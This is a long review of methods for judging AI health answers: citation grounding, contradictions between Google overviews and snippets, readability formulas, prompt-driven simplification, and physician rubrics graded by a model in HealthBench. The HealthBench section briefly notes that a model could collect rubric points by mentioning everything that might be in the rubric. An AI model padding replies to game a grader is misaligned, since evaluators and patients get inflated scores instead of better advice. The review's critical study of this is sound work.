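A grounding check passes both statements in the middle column, including the dangerous one. Both statements in the top row pass an accuracy check, although the citation for one of them is useless.

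Agnoli and colleagues tested whether better-grounded overviews were also more accurate and complete. They had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against lists of points that physicians had written for each question. The correlation between grounding and the combined score for accuracy and completeness was 0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Overviews without citations scored 40.4% on average, and those with citations scored 39.2%.

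The researchers suggest that the sources may be out of date, that the model may rely more on what it learned in training than on the pages it finds, or that it may write the answer first and look for matching citations afterwards. They can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

The measures of accuracy and grounding may also have hidden a relationship. Of the accuracy points that overviews lost, 89% were for omissions and 11% for false statements. Grounding concerns only what an overview states, so it could hardly predict what was missing. The grounding scores were also imprecise, because they rested on about four statements per overview and a classifier that failed to recognise a quarter of supported statements. Random error of this kind pushes a correlation towards zero. Among short, single questions the correlation was 0.06, which is still very weak. The result is good evidence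 that a grounding score can't replace an accuracy score, but weaker evidence that citing sources does nothing to prevent false statements.

A chatbot's references can be a poor guide to the accuracy of its answers. Bhattacharyya and colleagues wrote that their findings "call into question the credibility of any medical information provided by ChatGPT". But they had not checked whether the text of the papers ChatGPT wrote was correct, and they acknowledged that it might be better than the references. In the rosacea study, Claude invented the fewest references but got the lowest accuracy score from a dermatologist who did not know which chatbot had written each answer. Claude averaged 3.90 out of 5, compared with 4.35 for ChatGPT and 4.40 for DeepSeek.

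Citation checks measure whether readers can verify an answer. An invented reference wastes their time, and a real one that doesn't support the statement may give them false confidence. Researchers should report these results alongside accuracy, but as a separate score.

### Contradictions and missing safeguards in pregnancy searches

Google also shows featured snippets, which are passages usually copied word for word from a single web page. A copied passage is almost by definition supported by its source, but it can still be wrong, or misleading without the text around it. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, checked whether snippets and AI Overviews agreed on baby care and pregnancy. On 8 and 9 April 2025, they ran 1,508 searches based on questions people had typed into Bing. An overview appeared for 84% of searches and a snippet for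 32.5%.

Trained coders looked for contradictions in the 322 searches that returned both. They compared the full answers, then only the text Google had highlighted, because some people read no further.

| Type of contradiction | Example | Full answers | Highlighted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct opposites | Feta cheese is "unsafe" or "safe" in pregnancy | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Different numbers | Baby acne clears up in "weeks or months" or in "a few days to a couple of weeks" | 18.7% | 23.2% |
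| Other mismatches | Both recommend sleeping on the left side, but only one mentions stillbirth | 11.8% | 14.9% |
| **All** | | **32.3%** | **40.7%** |

Most of the conflicts behind the headline figure of about one in three are milder than direct opposites, which appeared in only about six of the 322 pairs. Some of the other cases are debatable. For example, the coders counted a contradiction when one answer said babies can start cereal at around six months and the other said they can eat foods including cereal by seven or eight months, although both statements can be true.

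Direct conflicts are rare but can be serious. Feta made from unpasteurised milk can carry listeria, as smoked fish can, while pasteurised feta is generally considered safe. A reader who sees only "safe" or "unsafe" doesn't learn that the answer depends on pasteurisation. Highlighting can also leave out essential words. In a snippet about brie, Google highlighted "all mould-ripened soft cheeses with a white coating on the outside" but not the preceding advice to avoid them.

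Comparing two answers requires no reference standard, but it can't show which answer is wrong, and it misses errors that both share.

Hu and colleagues also looked for safeguards, meaning any advice to consult a health professional. They found none in 89.4% of overviews and 92.8% of snippets. Many questions, such as when babies start eating cereal, don't need a referral, so these figures aren't error rates. The researchers acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for which questions do. Agnoli and colleagues had such a standard for 413 emergency questions, because physicians had specified how urgently the person needed care. In September 2026, 94.9% of the overviews for those questions gave a referral with appropriate urgency.

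## What readability formulas measure

An answer can be correct, well sourced and complete but still too hard for some readers to follow. Researchers usually check for this with a readability formula. The score is based only on counts, such as the number of sentences and syllables, so it can't show whether readers know the words or whether the sentences make sense together.

### How the formulas work

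*Readability, reliability and quality of responses generated by ChatGPT, gemini, and perplexity* (Ozduran, Akkoc and colleagues, 2025) describes the formulas that chatbot studies commonly use, four of which are in the table. "Long words" have three or more syllables, although Gunning Fog leaves out some, such as compounds made of simpler words.

| Formula | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flesch Reading Ease | 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words) | Roughly 0 to 100; higher is easier |
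| Flesch-Kincaid | 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59 | US school grade |
| SMOG | 1.043 × √(30 × long words ÷ sentences) + 3.1291 | US school grade |
| Gunning Fog | 0.4 × (words ÷ sentences + 100 × long words ÷ words) | US school grade |

Two other common formulas, Coleman-Liau and the Automated Readability Index (ARI), use letter or character counts instead of syllable counts. A computer can count letters exactly but often has to estimate syllables.

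Take a passage of 100 words and 160 syllables in five sentences. The average sentence has 20 words and the average word has 1.6 syllables, so:

Flesch-Kincaid grade = 0.39 × 20 + 11.8 × 1.6 − 15.59 = 11.1

Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × 20 − 84.6 × 1.6 = 51.2

Now suppose an editor splits the passage into ten sentences but keeps the same words. The grade falls to 7.2 and Reading Ease rises to 61.3. If 15 of the words are long, Gunning Fog falls from 14.0 to 10.0 and SMOG from 13.0 to 10.1. The text scores three or four grades easier, although the editor hasn't replaced any difficult words or explained anything.

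A reply with a low reading grade can also give bad advice. Here is an invented reply to someone who is 32 weeks pregnant and has a bad headache: "Many pregnant women get bad headaches. Drink some water and lie down in a dark room. The pain should go by the next day. You do not need to call the clinic." Its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 1.5 and its Reading Ease is 98, but a woman with pre-eclampsia who followed this advice would stay at home when she needed urgent care.

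A much better reply would be: "A severe headache during pregnancy can be an emergency. Telephone your maternity hospital immediately." This has a grade of 15.0, the level of a third-year university student, and a Reading Ease of 0.3. It scores so badly because words like "emergency", "hospital" and "immediately" are long, even though almost every adult who speaks English knows them.

Some long medical terms are hard to avoid. *Quality and Readability of Four AI Chatbots Answering Search-Derived Patient Questions*, a September 2026 study of a hormone disorder, notes that answers about the disorder have to use words such as "hyperaldosteronism". It therefore treats a sixth-grade reading level as a demanding target that not every term can meet.

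### Where the sixth-grade target comes from

Chatbot studies usually compare their readability scores with a sixth-grade target, the reading level of a child of 11 or 12. Gül, Erdemir and colleagues (2024), in *How artificial intelligence can provide information about subdural hematoma*, attribute this target to the American Medical Association, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the US health department. But *Simplifying informed consent as a universal precaution* gives the NIH recommendation as seventh to eighth grade, and Basharat, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT and low back pain*, give it as eighth.

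Official reading-grade targets vary too. Mac, Ayre and colleagues (2024), in *The Readability Study*, list grade 5 to 6 or below from the US agency AHRQ for adults with low health literacy, grade 6 to 9 from the UK's National Health Service, and grade 8 from two Australian state health departments. They found no clear rationale for any of these thresholds.

Americans read at about an eighth- or ninth-grade level on average, according to AHRQ's *Why Does the Writing in a Health Care Quality Report Matter?*, so a text at that level would be too hard for many people. AHRQ's *Tip 6. Use Caution With Readability Formulas for Quality Reports* reports that people usually read three to five grades below the last grade they completed. Someone who finished high school may therefore read at a seventh- to ninth-grade level. These figures support a target below eighth grade, but they don't explain why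 it should be sixth grade specifically.

A target grade is also hard to interpret unless the formula is named. *Online Plain Language Tool and Health Information Quality* defines a SMOG grade as the level at which a reader should answer every comprehension question correctly. According to Ozduran and colleagues, most other formulas assume only about 50% to 75% comprehension, so SMOG tends to give higher grades. For example, in *Trust, Safety, and Accuracy*, Vissamsetty, Bhanusree and colleagues (2026) scored ChatGPT-4o's pregnancy answers at grade 7.5 on Flesch-Kincaid and 10.0 on SMOG.

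A SMOG grade of 6 allows only about one word of three or more syllables in every four sentences. An answer that used "pregnancy" once every four sentences would have no room for "hospital", "medicine" or "paracetamol".

### Six formulas applied to the same answers

The November 2026 wrist-injury study, *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, shows how much the choice of formula matters. On 3 August 2026, the researchers entered 11 searches into the chatbots exactly as Google Trends listed them, without asking for simple language. One search was "tfcc tear"; the TFCC is a structure of cartilage and ligaments in the wrist. The table gives each chatbot's median score.

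| Formula | ChatGPT 5.5 | Perplexity | Copilot | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flesch-Kincaid | 8.1 | 9.1 | 11.1 | 11.2 | 6 or below |
| ARI | 10.4 | 11.1 | 13.8 | 12.4 | 6 or below |
| SMOG | 10.8 | 11.6 | 12.5 | 13.3 | 6 or below |
| Gunning Fog | 11.2 | 12.0 | 13.8 | 14.5 | 6 or below |
| Coleman-Liau | 11.4 | 12.4 | 15.9 | 13.1 | 6 or below |
| Reading Ease | 53.3 | 53.5 | 37.9 | 46.6 | 80 or above |

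ChatGPT's reading grade varied by more than three grades depending on the formula, from 8.1 on Flesch-Kincaid to 11.4 on Coleman-Liau. The lower score is just above the Australian target of grade 8, while the higher one suits a reader near the end of high school. Copilot's scores varied by nearly five grades. Gemini's answers scored as the hardest to read on Flesch-Kincaid, SMOG and Gunning Fog, and Copilot's on the other three formulas.

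None of the chatbots' 44 answers met the sixth-grade target on any formula. The finding that the answers are above sixth-grade level is therefore solid, but how far above depends on the formula.

ChatGPT and Perplexity had almost the same Reading Ease scores but differed by a full grade on Flesch-Kincaid. This can happen because Flesch-Kincaid gives sentence length, relative to syllables per word, nearly three times as much weight as Reading Ease does. The median scores would be consistent with sentences of about nine words from ChatGPT and 13 from Perplexity, with slightly longer words from ChatGPT. If so, ChatGPT would mainly need shorter words to reach grade 6, because its sentences are already short.

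For a text that averages ten words per sentence, a Reading Ease score of 80 is equivalent to a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 4.6. Such a text can therefore meet the sixth-grade target on the Flesch-Kincaid scale but miss the sixth-grade target for Reading Ease.

### Errors in the counting

All six formulas depend on the number of sentences, but chatbots often write headings and bullet points that don't end in a full stop. Our Languages' *Readability formulas, programs and tools*, from the Canadian government, explains that formulas count from one full stop to the next, so they treat a list as a long sentence even though lists help readers. Software that counts every line as a sentence has the opposite problem. For a list of eight three-word bullet points, sentence length adds 9.4 grades to the Flesch-Kincaid score if the software counts one 24-word sentence, but only 1.2 grades if it counts eight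 sentences.

Different programs can therefore give very different scores for the same formula. *Comparison of Readability Scores for Written Health Information Across Formulas* (Mac, Ayre and colleagues, 2022) tested eight calculators on ten US government health pages. For a page on risk factors for diabetes, ARI scores ranged from 7.0 to 19.9. After the researchers removed incomplete sentences and stray full stops, the scores from all six calculators that offered the ARI fell between 10.0 and 11.0. But for half the pages, this cleaning removed more than a fifth of the text, so the more consistent scores covered only part of what a patient would read.

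The choice of software can change which chatbot's answers look easier to read. Gül and colleagues put questions about bleeding around the brain to three chatbots in January 2024 and scored the answers with two online calculators. The table shows the median Flesch-Kincaid grades for two of the chatbots.

| | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| First calculator | 16.1 | 14.7 |
| Second calculator | 14.1 | 15.3 |
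| Average of the two | 15.3 | 15.3 |

Perplexity's answers scored as significantly easier to read on the first calculator and significantly harder on the second. Averaging the scores removed the difference but didn't show which calculator was right.

Ozduran and colleagues used the same two calculators to score answers about pain, collected in May 2024. Their paper reports, without comment, that one of Perplexity's answers had a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 49.6 on the first calculator. An answer would need sentences averaging more than 100 words to score that high, so the calculator probably counted a list as a single sentence.

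SMOG has a further problem because it was designed for samples of 30 sentences. For other lengths, the formula scales the number of long words to a 30-sentence equivalent. In the wrist-injury study, 34 of the 44 answers had fewer than 30 sentences. The shortest had seven, so each long word in it counted as more than four.

Gül et al. and Ozduran et al. both print the SMOG formula without scaling the number of long words to a 30-sentence sample. For a five-sentence passage with 15 long words, the unscaled formula gives grade 7.2 instead of 13.0. Their calculators may have applied the scaling anyway, but anyone who used the printed formula would get grades that are much too low for short answers.

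The Harvard School of Public Health also warns that grade-level tools based on English syllables don't suit many other languages. For example, SMOG counts "Bluthochdruck", the German for "high blood pressure", as a long word because it has three syllables, but none of the words in the English phrase are long enough to count. Researchers therefore need a formula fitted to the language they are testing, and its scores can't be compared directly with English ones.

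### Do the scores predict what readers understand?

The formulas' creators fitted them to reading tests, often using school texts. The most direct test of whether the scores also predict how well adults understand health information found no effect. In 2023, Mac and colleagues' *Readability Study* randomly assigned 2,235 Australian adults to read about sciatica and knee arthritis at grade 8, 10, 12 or 14, as measured by SMOG. The researchers shortened words and sentences and sometimes added bullet points, but kept the overall length and main messages the same.

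Participants then answered 14 questions, and the four groups averaged 9.0, 9.1, 8.9 and 9.1 correct, from the easiest text to the hardest. With more than 550 people in each group, the trial should have detected a difference of half a point. The easier texts also didn't help people with low health literacy, who scored about two points lower than those with high health literacy. However, the trial didn't test a sixth-grade text. It also recruited from an online survey panel, so it may have missed people with the weakest reading skills, who might benefit most from easier text.

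Fuller rewriting does seem to help readers understand a text. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) used Google's Gemini models to simplify texts on six subjects while losing as little information as possible. In a randomised study of 4,563 people, those who read the simplified versions answered 48.2% of questions correctly, compared with 44.3% for those who read the originals.

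Stephan, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports*, found a much larger effect with German hospital reports, which doctors had written for other doctors. In late 2024, the researchers had ChatGPT 4.0 rewrite five reports for a reading age of 11 to 12, and they gave each of 576 people without medical training either an original or a rewritten version. For a scan report, correct answers rose from 53.7% to 80.3%. Yet average Reading Ease rose only from 22.9 to 48.4, so the rewriting would have failed if judged only by the usual target of 80.

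These results probably differ because rewriting can define terms and make the main point clearer, while Mac and colleagues changed little except word and sentence length. Shorter words and sentences improve a formula's score in both cases, so the score doesn't show whether a change made the explanation more helpful or was only cosmetic.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared readability formulas with people's ratings of how easy 60 summaries of scientific papers were to read. The correlation with those ratings was only 0.16 for Flesch-Kincaid, 0.36 for Coleman-Liau, and between 0.45 and 0.56 for five language models.

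One summary in that study described a breath test for acute respiratory distress syndrome. Readers gave it 4.05 out of 5, but most formulas placed it at college level or above. The summary explained the syndrome as "a very serious lung disease", which helps readers, but formulas don't take such explanations into account.

The formulas do better on some other texts. Across the five datasets in *Readability Reconsidered* (2025), scores from the two Flesch formulas mostly had correlations of 0.3 to 0.6 with human judgements, ignoring the sign. Measures based on language models again did better, with correlations of up to 0.73.

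In *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025) measured reading ease during reading, rather than afterwards through ratings or comprehension tests. They tracked the eye movements of 638 adults reading news articles in original and simplified versions, then tested whether the change in a text's readability score predicted how much easier it had become to read. Formulas, commercial tools and language models, including GPT-5, all predicted this poorly. Simple properties such as word length and word predictability were generally better predictors. The simplified versions had only about four fewer words per sentence, so the formulas might do better on texts that differ more.

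Consistent with this evidence, AHRQ recommends treating a high grade-level score as a warning to recheck long words and sentences, rather than as a measure of whether people will understand the text.

### Asking the chatbot for a simpler answer

Someone who finds an answer too hard can ask the chatbot for easier words. Several studies have tested what happens when the request names a school grade:

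- *Assessing the accuracy and readability of ChatGPT 4.0's original and simplified responses* covered hip surgery.
- *Evaluating the Readability of Pediatric Neurocutaneous Syndromes–Related Patient Education Material* covered inherited conditions that affect children's skin and nerves.
- Basharat and colleagues put 25 questions about back pain to GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

| Subject and model | Grade requested | Default grade | Grade after the request |
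|---|---|---|---|
| Hip surgery, ChatGPT 4.0 | 6 | 11.1 | 7.1 |
| Skin and nerve conditions, ChatGPT-4 | 6 | 15.4 | 9.5 |
| Back pain, GPT-4.5 | 8 | Not given | 8.1 |
| Back pain, GPT-4.5 | 6 | Not given | 8.3 |
| Back pain, GPT-4.5 | 4 | Not given | 5.8 (median) |

Asking chatbots for a sixth-grade reading level lowered the grade by four to six levels where there were default answers to compare with, but the answers were still one to three and a half grades above sixth. The study of skin and nerve conditions averaged the scores from eight formulas, and the other two studies used Flesch-Kincaid. In the back pain study, asking for a sixth-grade level gave much the same result as asking for an eighth-grade level.

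Some requests for simpler text work better than others. In *AI-generated explanations in kidney transplantation* (2026), asking for an eighth-grade reading level or lower raised the average Reading Ease score from 23.6 to 62.4. None of the new explanations required high-school reading ability.

The wording of a prompt greatly affects the reading grade of the answer. In *Unlocking the Ability of Generative Artificial Intelligence to Improve Health Communication*, Amin, Skaggs and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT explain 200 children's conditions and symptoms using 36 different prompts, and averaged the grades from four formulas. When the prompt began "I am a sixth grader", the median grade was 12.0. When it began "You are a health literacy tool" and asked for an explanation for a sixth grader, the median was 8.2. Even the most successful prompt, which asked for first-grade text with basic words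 and short sentences, produced a median of 6.6. To get closer to fifth or sixth grade, the researchers had to generate all 36 versions and pick the one with the best score.

### What simpler answers leave out

Evidence on whether simpler answers lose accuracy is mixed. Basharat and colleagues had three doctors score GPT-4.5's answers from 1 (incorrect) to 3 (correct). The fourth-grade answers averaged 0.29 points lower than the default ones, a statistically significant drop. The sixth-grade answers averaged 2.84, about the same as the average for all prompts. Most faulty answers left something out, typically important safety advice or part of the diagnosis, and few answers were completely wrong.

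Some of the loss may have come from the prompt, which began "I am a 4th grader". When asked what could have caused the back pain, ChatGPT suggested the user might have "played too hard". That is a sensible reply to a child but not to an adult who wants easy words. The answers were also short, with a median of 19 words at sixth grade, which left little room for warning signs.

In Amin and colleagues' study, specialists made no changes to 93.5% of the explanations at the easiest level. But those explanations had a median of 97 words, compared with 357 at the hardest level, so they must have contained less detail. The specialists added only what they considered important, so leaving out less important details didn't count as an error.

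Stephan and colleagues looked for lost information more systematically. They listed the medical content of each hospital report, had ChatGPT simplify the report ten times, and checked every version against the list. They found no relevant information missing. However, simplifying a complete text is easier than deciding what to include in a new answer, and they had instructed ChatGPT to keep all the clinical information.

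Simplifying a text can improve its readability scores but introduce errors. *ChatGPT improves readability in validated spine patient-reported outcome measures* (2026) reports on 77 questionnaires for patients with back problems that ChatGPT 4.0 simplified. The simplified versions met the sixth-grade target on seven of nine formulas, but 59.7% contained at least one content error. ChatGPT dropped or simplified important time frames in 18% and weakened critical wording in 10%. Questionnaires depend on exact wording more than most health advice does, so this error rate may not apply to ordinary answers. But the same kind of change could turn "call the maternity unit today" into "talk to your doctor".

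The US Medicare agency's *Toolkit Part 7* warns that requiring text to meet a grade level can do harm. A chatbot could lower the grade level of its answer about headaches in pregnancy by deleting the sentence about pre-eclampsia, a five-syllable word. A better version would keep the warning and explain it: "This can be a sign of a blood pressure problem that can harm you and your baby."

### Is it fair to test the default answer?

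The default answer is what people see if they ask a health question without saying how it should be answered, so it is reasonable to test. It matters most for people who read poorly, who may not realise they have misunderstood an answer or may be embarrassed to ask for an easier one. Few of them are likely to know what a sixth-grade reading level is, let alone write a prompt that starts with "You are a health literacy tool".

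Chatbots can simplify their answers when asked, so the score of a default answer doesn't measure the simplest one they can give. In the hip surgery study, asking for a simplified version, without naming a school grade, lowered the grade level from 11.1 to 8.2 and cut the average answer from 739 words to 343. The model versions named in these simplification studies date from February 2025 or earlier, and current models may follow such requests more closely.

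A fairer study would score both the default answer and the reply to an ordinary follow-up such as "Can you say that more simply?" Clinicians would check whether the second answer kept every warning from the first, and patients would answer questions about what they should do next.

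## Physician-written rubrics applied by a grading model

To check whether an answer includes every necessary warning, someone has to list the warnings and compare the answer with the list. Clinicians can do this for 20 or 50 answers, but could hardly do it for thousands every time a company releases a model. For HealthBench, a test OpenAI published in May 2025, physicians wrote the lists once, and a grading model compares the answers with them.

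### How HealthBench works

OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The test has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 grading criteria. The conversations imitate real use, though language models generated some of them and others came from people trying to make models fail. The users are lay people or clinicians, and many conversations run over several messages. Each conversation belongs to one of seven themes, such as emergency referrals or "context seeking", where the user has left out something the answer depends on.

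The model being tested writes the next reply in a conversation. The grading model, GPT-4.1, then decides whether the reply meets each criterion in that conversation's rubric, with no partial credit. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Agnoli and colleagues took questions from HealthBench for their study of AI Overviews. The median rubric for those questions had 12 criteria, and about 30% of all the criteria had negative point values. One criterion gives 7 points for saying that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and another takes off 8 points for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose.

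The score for a reply is:

score = points for all the criteria it meets ÷ total positive points available

An invented rubric for the headache question at 32 weeks of pregnancy shows how this works:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the person to get a medical check today | +7 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains that the headache may be a sign of pre-eclampsia | +5 | No | No |
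| Recommends ibuprofen | −8 | No | Yes |
| **Score** | | 7/12 = 58% | −1/12 = −8% |

The harmful advice lowers reply B's score by 67 percentage points only because this rubric is short. On a longer rubric, a reply could give harmful advice and still score high. If the rubric had 60 positive points, for example, a reply that earned all of them and also recommended ibuprofen would score 52/60, or 87%.

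Published descriptions differ on how negative scores are handled. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes a procedure that raises each reply's negative score to zero before averaging. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes one that keeps negative scores for individual replies and raises only a negative average to zero. Replies A and B average 29% under the first procedure and 25% under the second.

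OpenAI's own results suggest that negative scores for individual replies count toward the average, and that only a negative average is raised to zero. GPT-4o scored 0.0% on HealthBench Hard, a set of about 1,000 difficult conversations. If each negative score had counted as zero, nearly all of GPT-4o's replies would have had to score zero or less to produce that average. It is much more likely that positive and negative scores cancelled out, and the actual average may have been below zero.

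### How well the grading model agrees with physicians

To check GPT-4.1's grading, OpenAI had physicians judge whether replies met certain criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting data, which contain 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion. The physicians chose "met" in 77% of verdicts. Most cases had two physicians, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

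Because "met" is so common, a grader that always chose it would be right 77% of the time. Researchers therefore use macro-F1, which gives "met" and "not met" equal weight. The F1 score for "met" is:

F1 = 2 × cases both marked "met" ÷ (grader's "met" verdicts + physician's "met" verdicts)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", and perfect agreement gives 1. A grader that always chose "met" would get 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", an average of 0.44.

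OpenAI reported a macro-F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians' grades. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check in 2026 on 3,000 of the physician-graded examples and got 0.707, compared with 0.681 when they measured physicians against one another.

If GPT-4.1 and a physician each marked 77 of 100 cases as met, a macro-F1 of 0.707 would mean that they disagreed on about 21 cases. GPT-4.1 would find only about 13 of the 23 failures that the physician found, and would report about ten that the physician did not. Cohen's kappa would be about 0.41, compared with 0.21 between the two specialists who graded GPT-4o's pregnancy answers. However, judging whether an answer meets one criterion is easier than grading the whole answer.

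GPT-4.1 is thus about as good a grader as another physician would be, but the physicians in the group often disagree. These figures don't show how often GPT-4.1 is right, because there is no settled answer to compare its grade with when two physicians disagree.

Differences in how strict physicians are explain little of their disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, but no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. De Vries and colleagues' study includes an example of missing context, in which a woman had lost amniotic fluid but the week of pregnancy was not stated.

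Physicians disagreed most often on the criteria for seeking context (30.0%), then on those for emergency referrals (25.8%). Test writers could get more agreement by adding the missing details to the questions, but they would no longer be testing whether a chatbot asks for them.

Random grading errors partly cancel out over thousands of criteria, so a model's overall score can be stable even though many single verdicts are doubtful. But consistent errors still skew the score. If the grading model tends to treat a confident tone as a sign of accuracy, for example, every model that writes in that tone gets too high a score.

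The check also covered only 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations, not the thousands that were each written for one conversation. *PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026) tested a grading model on specific criteria, using questions that patients and carers had sent to a pancreatic cancer helpline. On 424 criteria, GPT-5's agreement with two doctors training in oncology averaged a kappa of 0.53, about the same as the doctors' agreement with each other (0.52). This suggests that grading models can also match physicians on detailed medical criteria, at least in one specialty.

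### Scores from GPT-4o to the newest models

OpenAI published these results when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-5 thinking reasons at length before it replies, unlike GPT-5 main.

| Measure | GPT-4o | o3 | GPT-5 main | GPT-5 thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 32.0% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 67.2% |
| HealthBench Hard | 0.0% | 31.6% | 25.5% | 46.2% |
| HealthBench Consensus | 88.7% | 92.8% | 94.3% | 95.7% |
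| Errors in urgent situations | 20.6% | 3.4% | 1.8% | 0.4% |

The Consensus version uses only criteria that at least two physicians validated. GPT-4o scored 88.7% on it and 32.0% on the full test, so the choice of criteria affects the score more here than the choice between GPT-4o and GPT-5. Agnoli and colleagues graded Google's AI Overviews at 38.2% on a subset of the questions, a score that would look much better or worse depending on which version a reader had in mind.

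The fall in errors in urgent situations is probably the most important result for patients. Judging by OpenAI's figures, GPT-4o failed about one urgent criterion in five, and GPT-5 thinking failed about one in 250 (0.4%). But GPT-4.1 graded these replies too, and its error rate is far higher than one in 250. The improvement is too large to be due to grading errors, but the exact rate of 0.4% is less reliable.

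HealthBench now barely separates models. *InclusionMed* (2026), a comparison of medical benchmarks published in November, tested eight models on it, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to the much smaller Qwen3.8 27B, and left it out of its index because the standard deviation of the scores was no more than 4 points. Even small models may have learned to meet most of the criteria. The remaining points may also depend on borderline criteria, where the grading model's verdict is close to random.

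Without HealthBench, the index had no test of answers for patients and the public. The researchers kept HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026 to test replies to clinicians. It has 525 cases and uses GPT-5.4 as its grading model. It lowers the scores of long replies because a model could otherwise collect points by mentioning everything that might be in the rubric. Scores on HealthBench and HealthBench Professional aren't comparable.

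OpenAI deliberately made HealthBench Professional difficult. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the cases came from doctors looking for weaknesses in the models, and that the hardest conversations were over-represented by a factor of 3.5. In April, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 when used in ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version with medical search. The later GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4, according to OpenAI's launch table as reproduced by the software company Vellum.

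A reply would score 100 only if it included everything that the rubric's writers wanted, so a score of 59.0 does not mean that 41% of the advice was wrong. Before the launch of ChatGPT for Clinicians, doctors tried it in 6,924 conversations from their everyday work and rated 99.6% of the replies safe and accurate. Those cases were easier than the ones graded with the rubric, and the doctors only had to find a reply acceptable.

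In the *InclusionMed* tests, the ten highest-ranked models on HealthBench Professional did best in obstetrics and gynaecology out of six named specialties, with a median score of 60.6. GPT-6 Astra scored 74.0, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.0 and Qwen3.8 Max scored 43.3. These scores are based on at most 64 cases and concern doctors' questions, so they are weak evidence of how the models would answer a pregnant woman.

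In the same tests, most models did worst on criteria about gathering and clarifying information, of which the median model met 66%. Unlike DISCERN, rubrics can detect this weakness because they can award points for asking relevant questions, such as how many weeks pregnant someone is.

### Physicians' answers to the same questions

OpenAI has also asked physicians to answer the test questions. In 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored them on HealthBench, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. On HealthBench Professional, physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, below both versions of GPT-5.4 and about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro (43.8).

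Physicians wrote both the replies and the rubrics, so a score of 43.7 means that the physicians who replied left out more than half of what the rubric writers wanted. Their replies aren't necessarily bad, since a doctor answering a colleague usually gives only the two or three points that matter. Models write more and cover more possibilities, which helps them score well on a rubric even after a deduction for length.

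OpenAI published a comparison in June 2026 that did not use a rubric. Physicians wrote replies to representative health conversations, again with unlimited time and internet access but without AI. Other physicians then reviewed 3,500 replies from physicians and models for accuracy, completeness, communication, instruction following and helpfulness for health decisions. They rated GPT-5.5 Instant, the model free ChatGPT users get, above the physicians on all five criteria, and found that it missed warning signs or failed to ask for context less often.

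This is a fairer comparison than the 2023 study that used Reddit replies, because the physicians had time and were taking part in a test. But OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether the reviewers knew which replies came from a model, how long the replies were, or how many conversations there were. The physicians also had to answer in writing, without the examination and follow-up questions they would rely on in a clinic. The result supports the claim that GPT-5.5 Instant writes better replies to health messages than physicians do, but it doesn't show whether patients who use it do better than those who see a doctor.

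### Objections to a developer's own test

OpenAI wrote HealthBench, chose one of its own models as the grader, and competes for the top score. It also uses the same kind of material to improve its models. Its network of more than 260 physicians has reviewed over 700,000 model replies, and OpenAI uses their feedback both to measure ChatGPT and to shape how it responds. A model can learn from such feedback what kind of reply earns points without seeing the test questions, though OpenAI's use of the feedback doesn't show that it trained its models on the HealthBench conversations.

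In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) reduced HealthBench criteria to 29 general principles, such as not inventing laboratory results, and rewarded a model in training for following them. The model improved on HealthBench conversations it had not seen. It also improved on a Chinese test with different criteria, so at least part of the gain was not specific to HealthBench.

OpenAI has responded to the charge of marking its own work by saying that the data are public and that its models also lead on outside tests, including Stanford's MedHELM. HealthBench Professional over-represents cases that were difficult for recent OpenAI models, according to the abstract reproduced on the website Wizwand. This may even have worked against OpenAI, because such a selection lowers the scores of those models more than the scores of competitors with different weaknesses.

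*InclusionMed* independently ran OpenAI's HealthBench Professional and found that GPT-6 Astra had the highest score in all six specialties. On the paper's full index of five tests, GPT-6 Astra came fourth, behind Gemini 4 Argon and two Claude models. This shows that a lead on OpenAI's test may not carry over to others, but it doesn't prove that the rubrics favour OpenAI, because the other tests involve different work, such as handling patient records.

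*GAPS* (2025), which presents a competing test, objects that physicians chose the points for each criterion without giving a reason, and that the criteria have no formal link to guidelines or to the strength of the evidence. In the invented headache rubric, for example, nobody could say why a same-day check is worth 7 points rather than 10. *GAPS* instead uses a program to derive its criteria from guidelines. This makes them easier to justify, but guidelines rarely cover how to word a reply to a frightened person.

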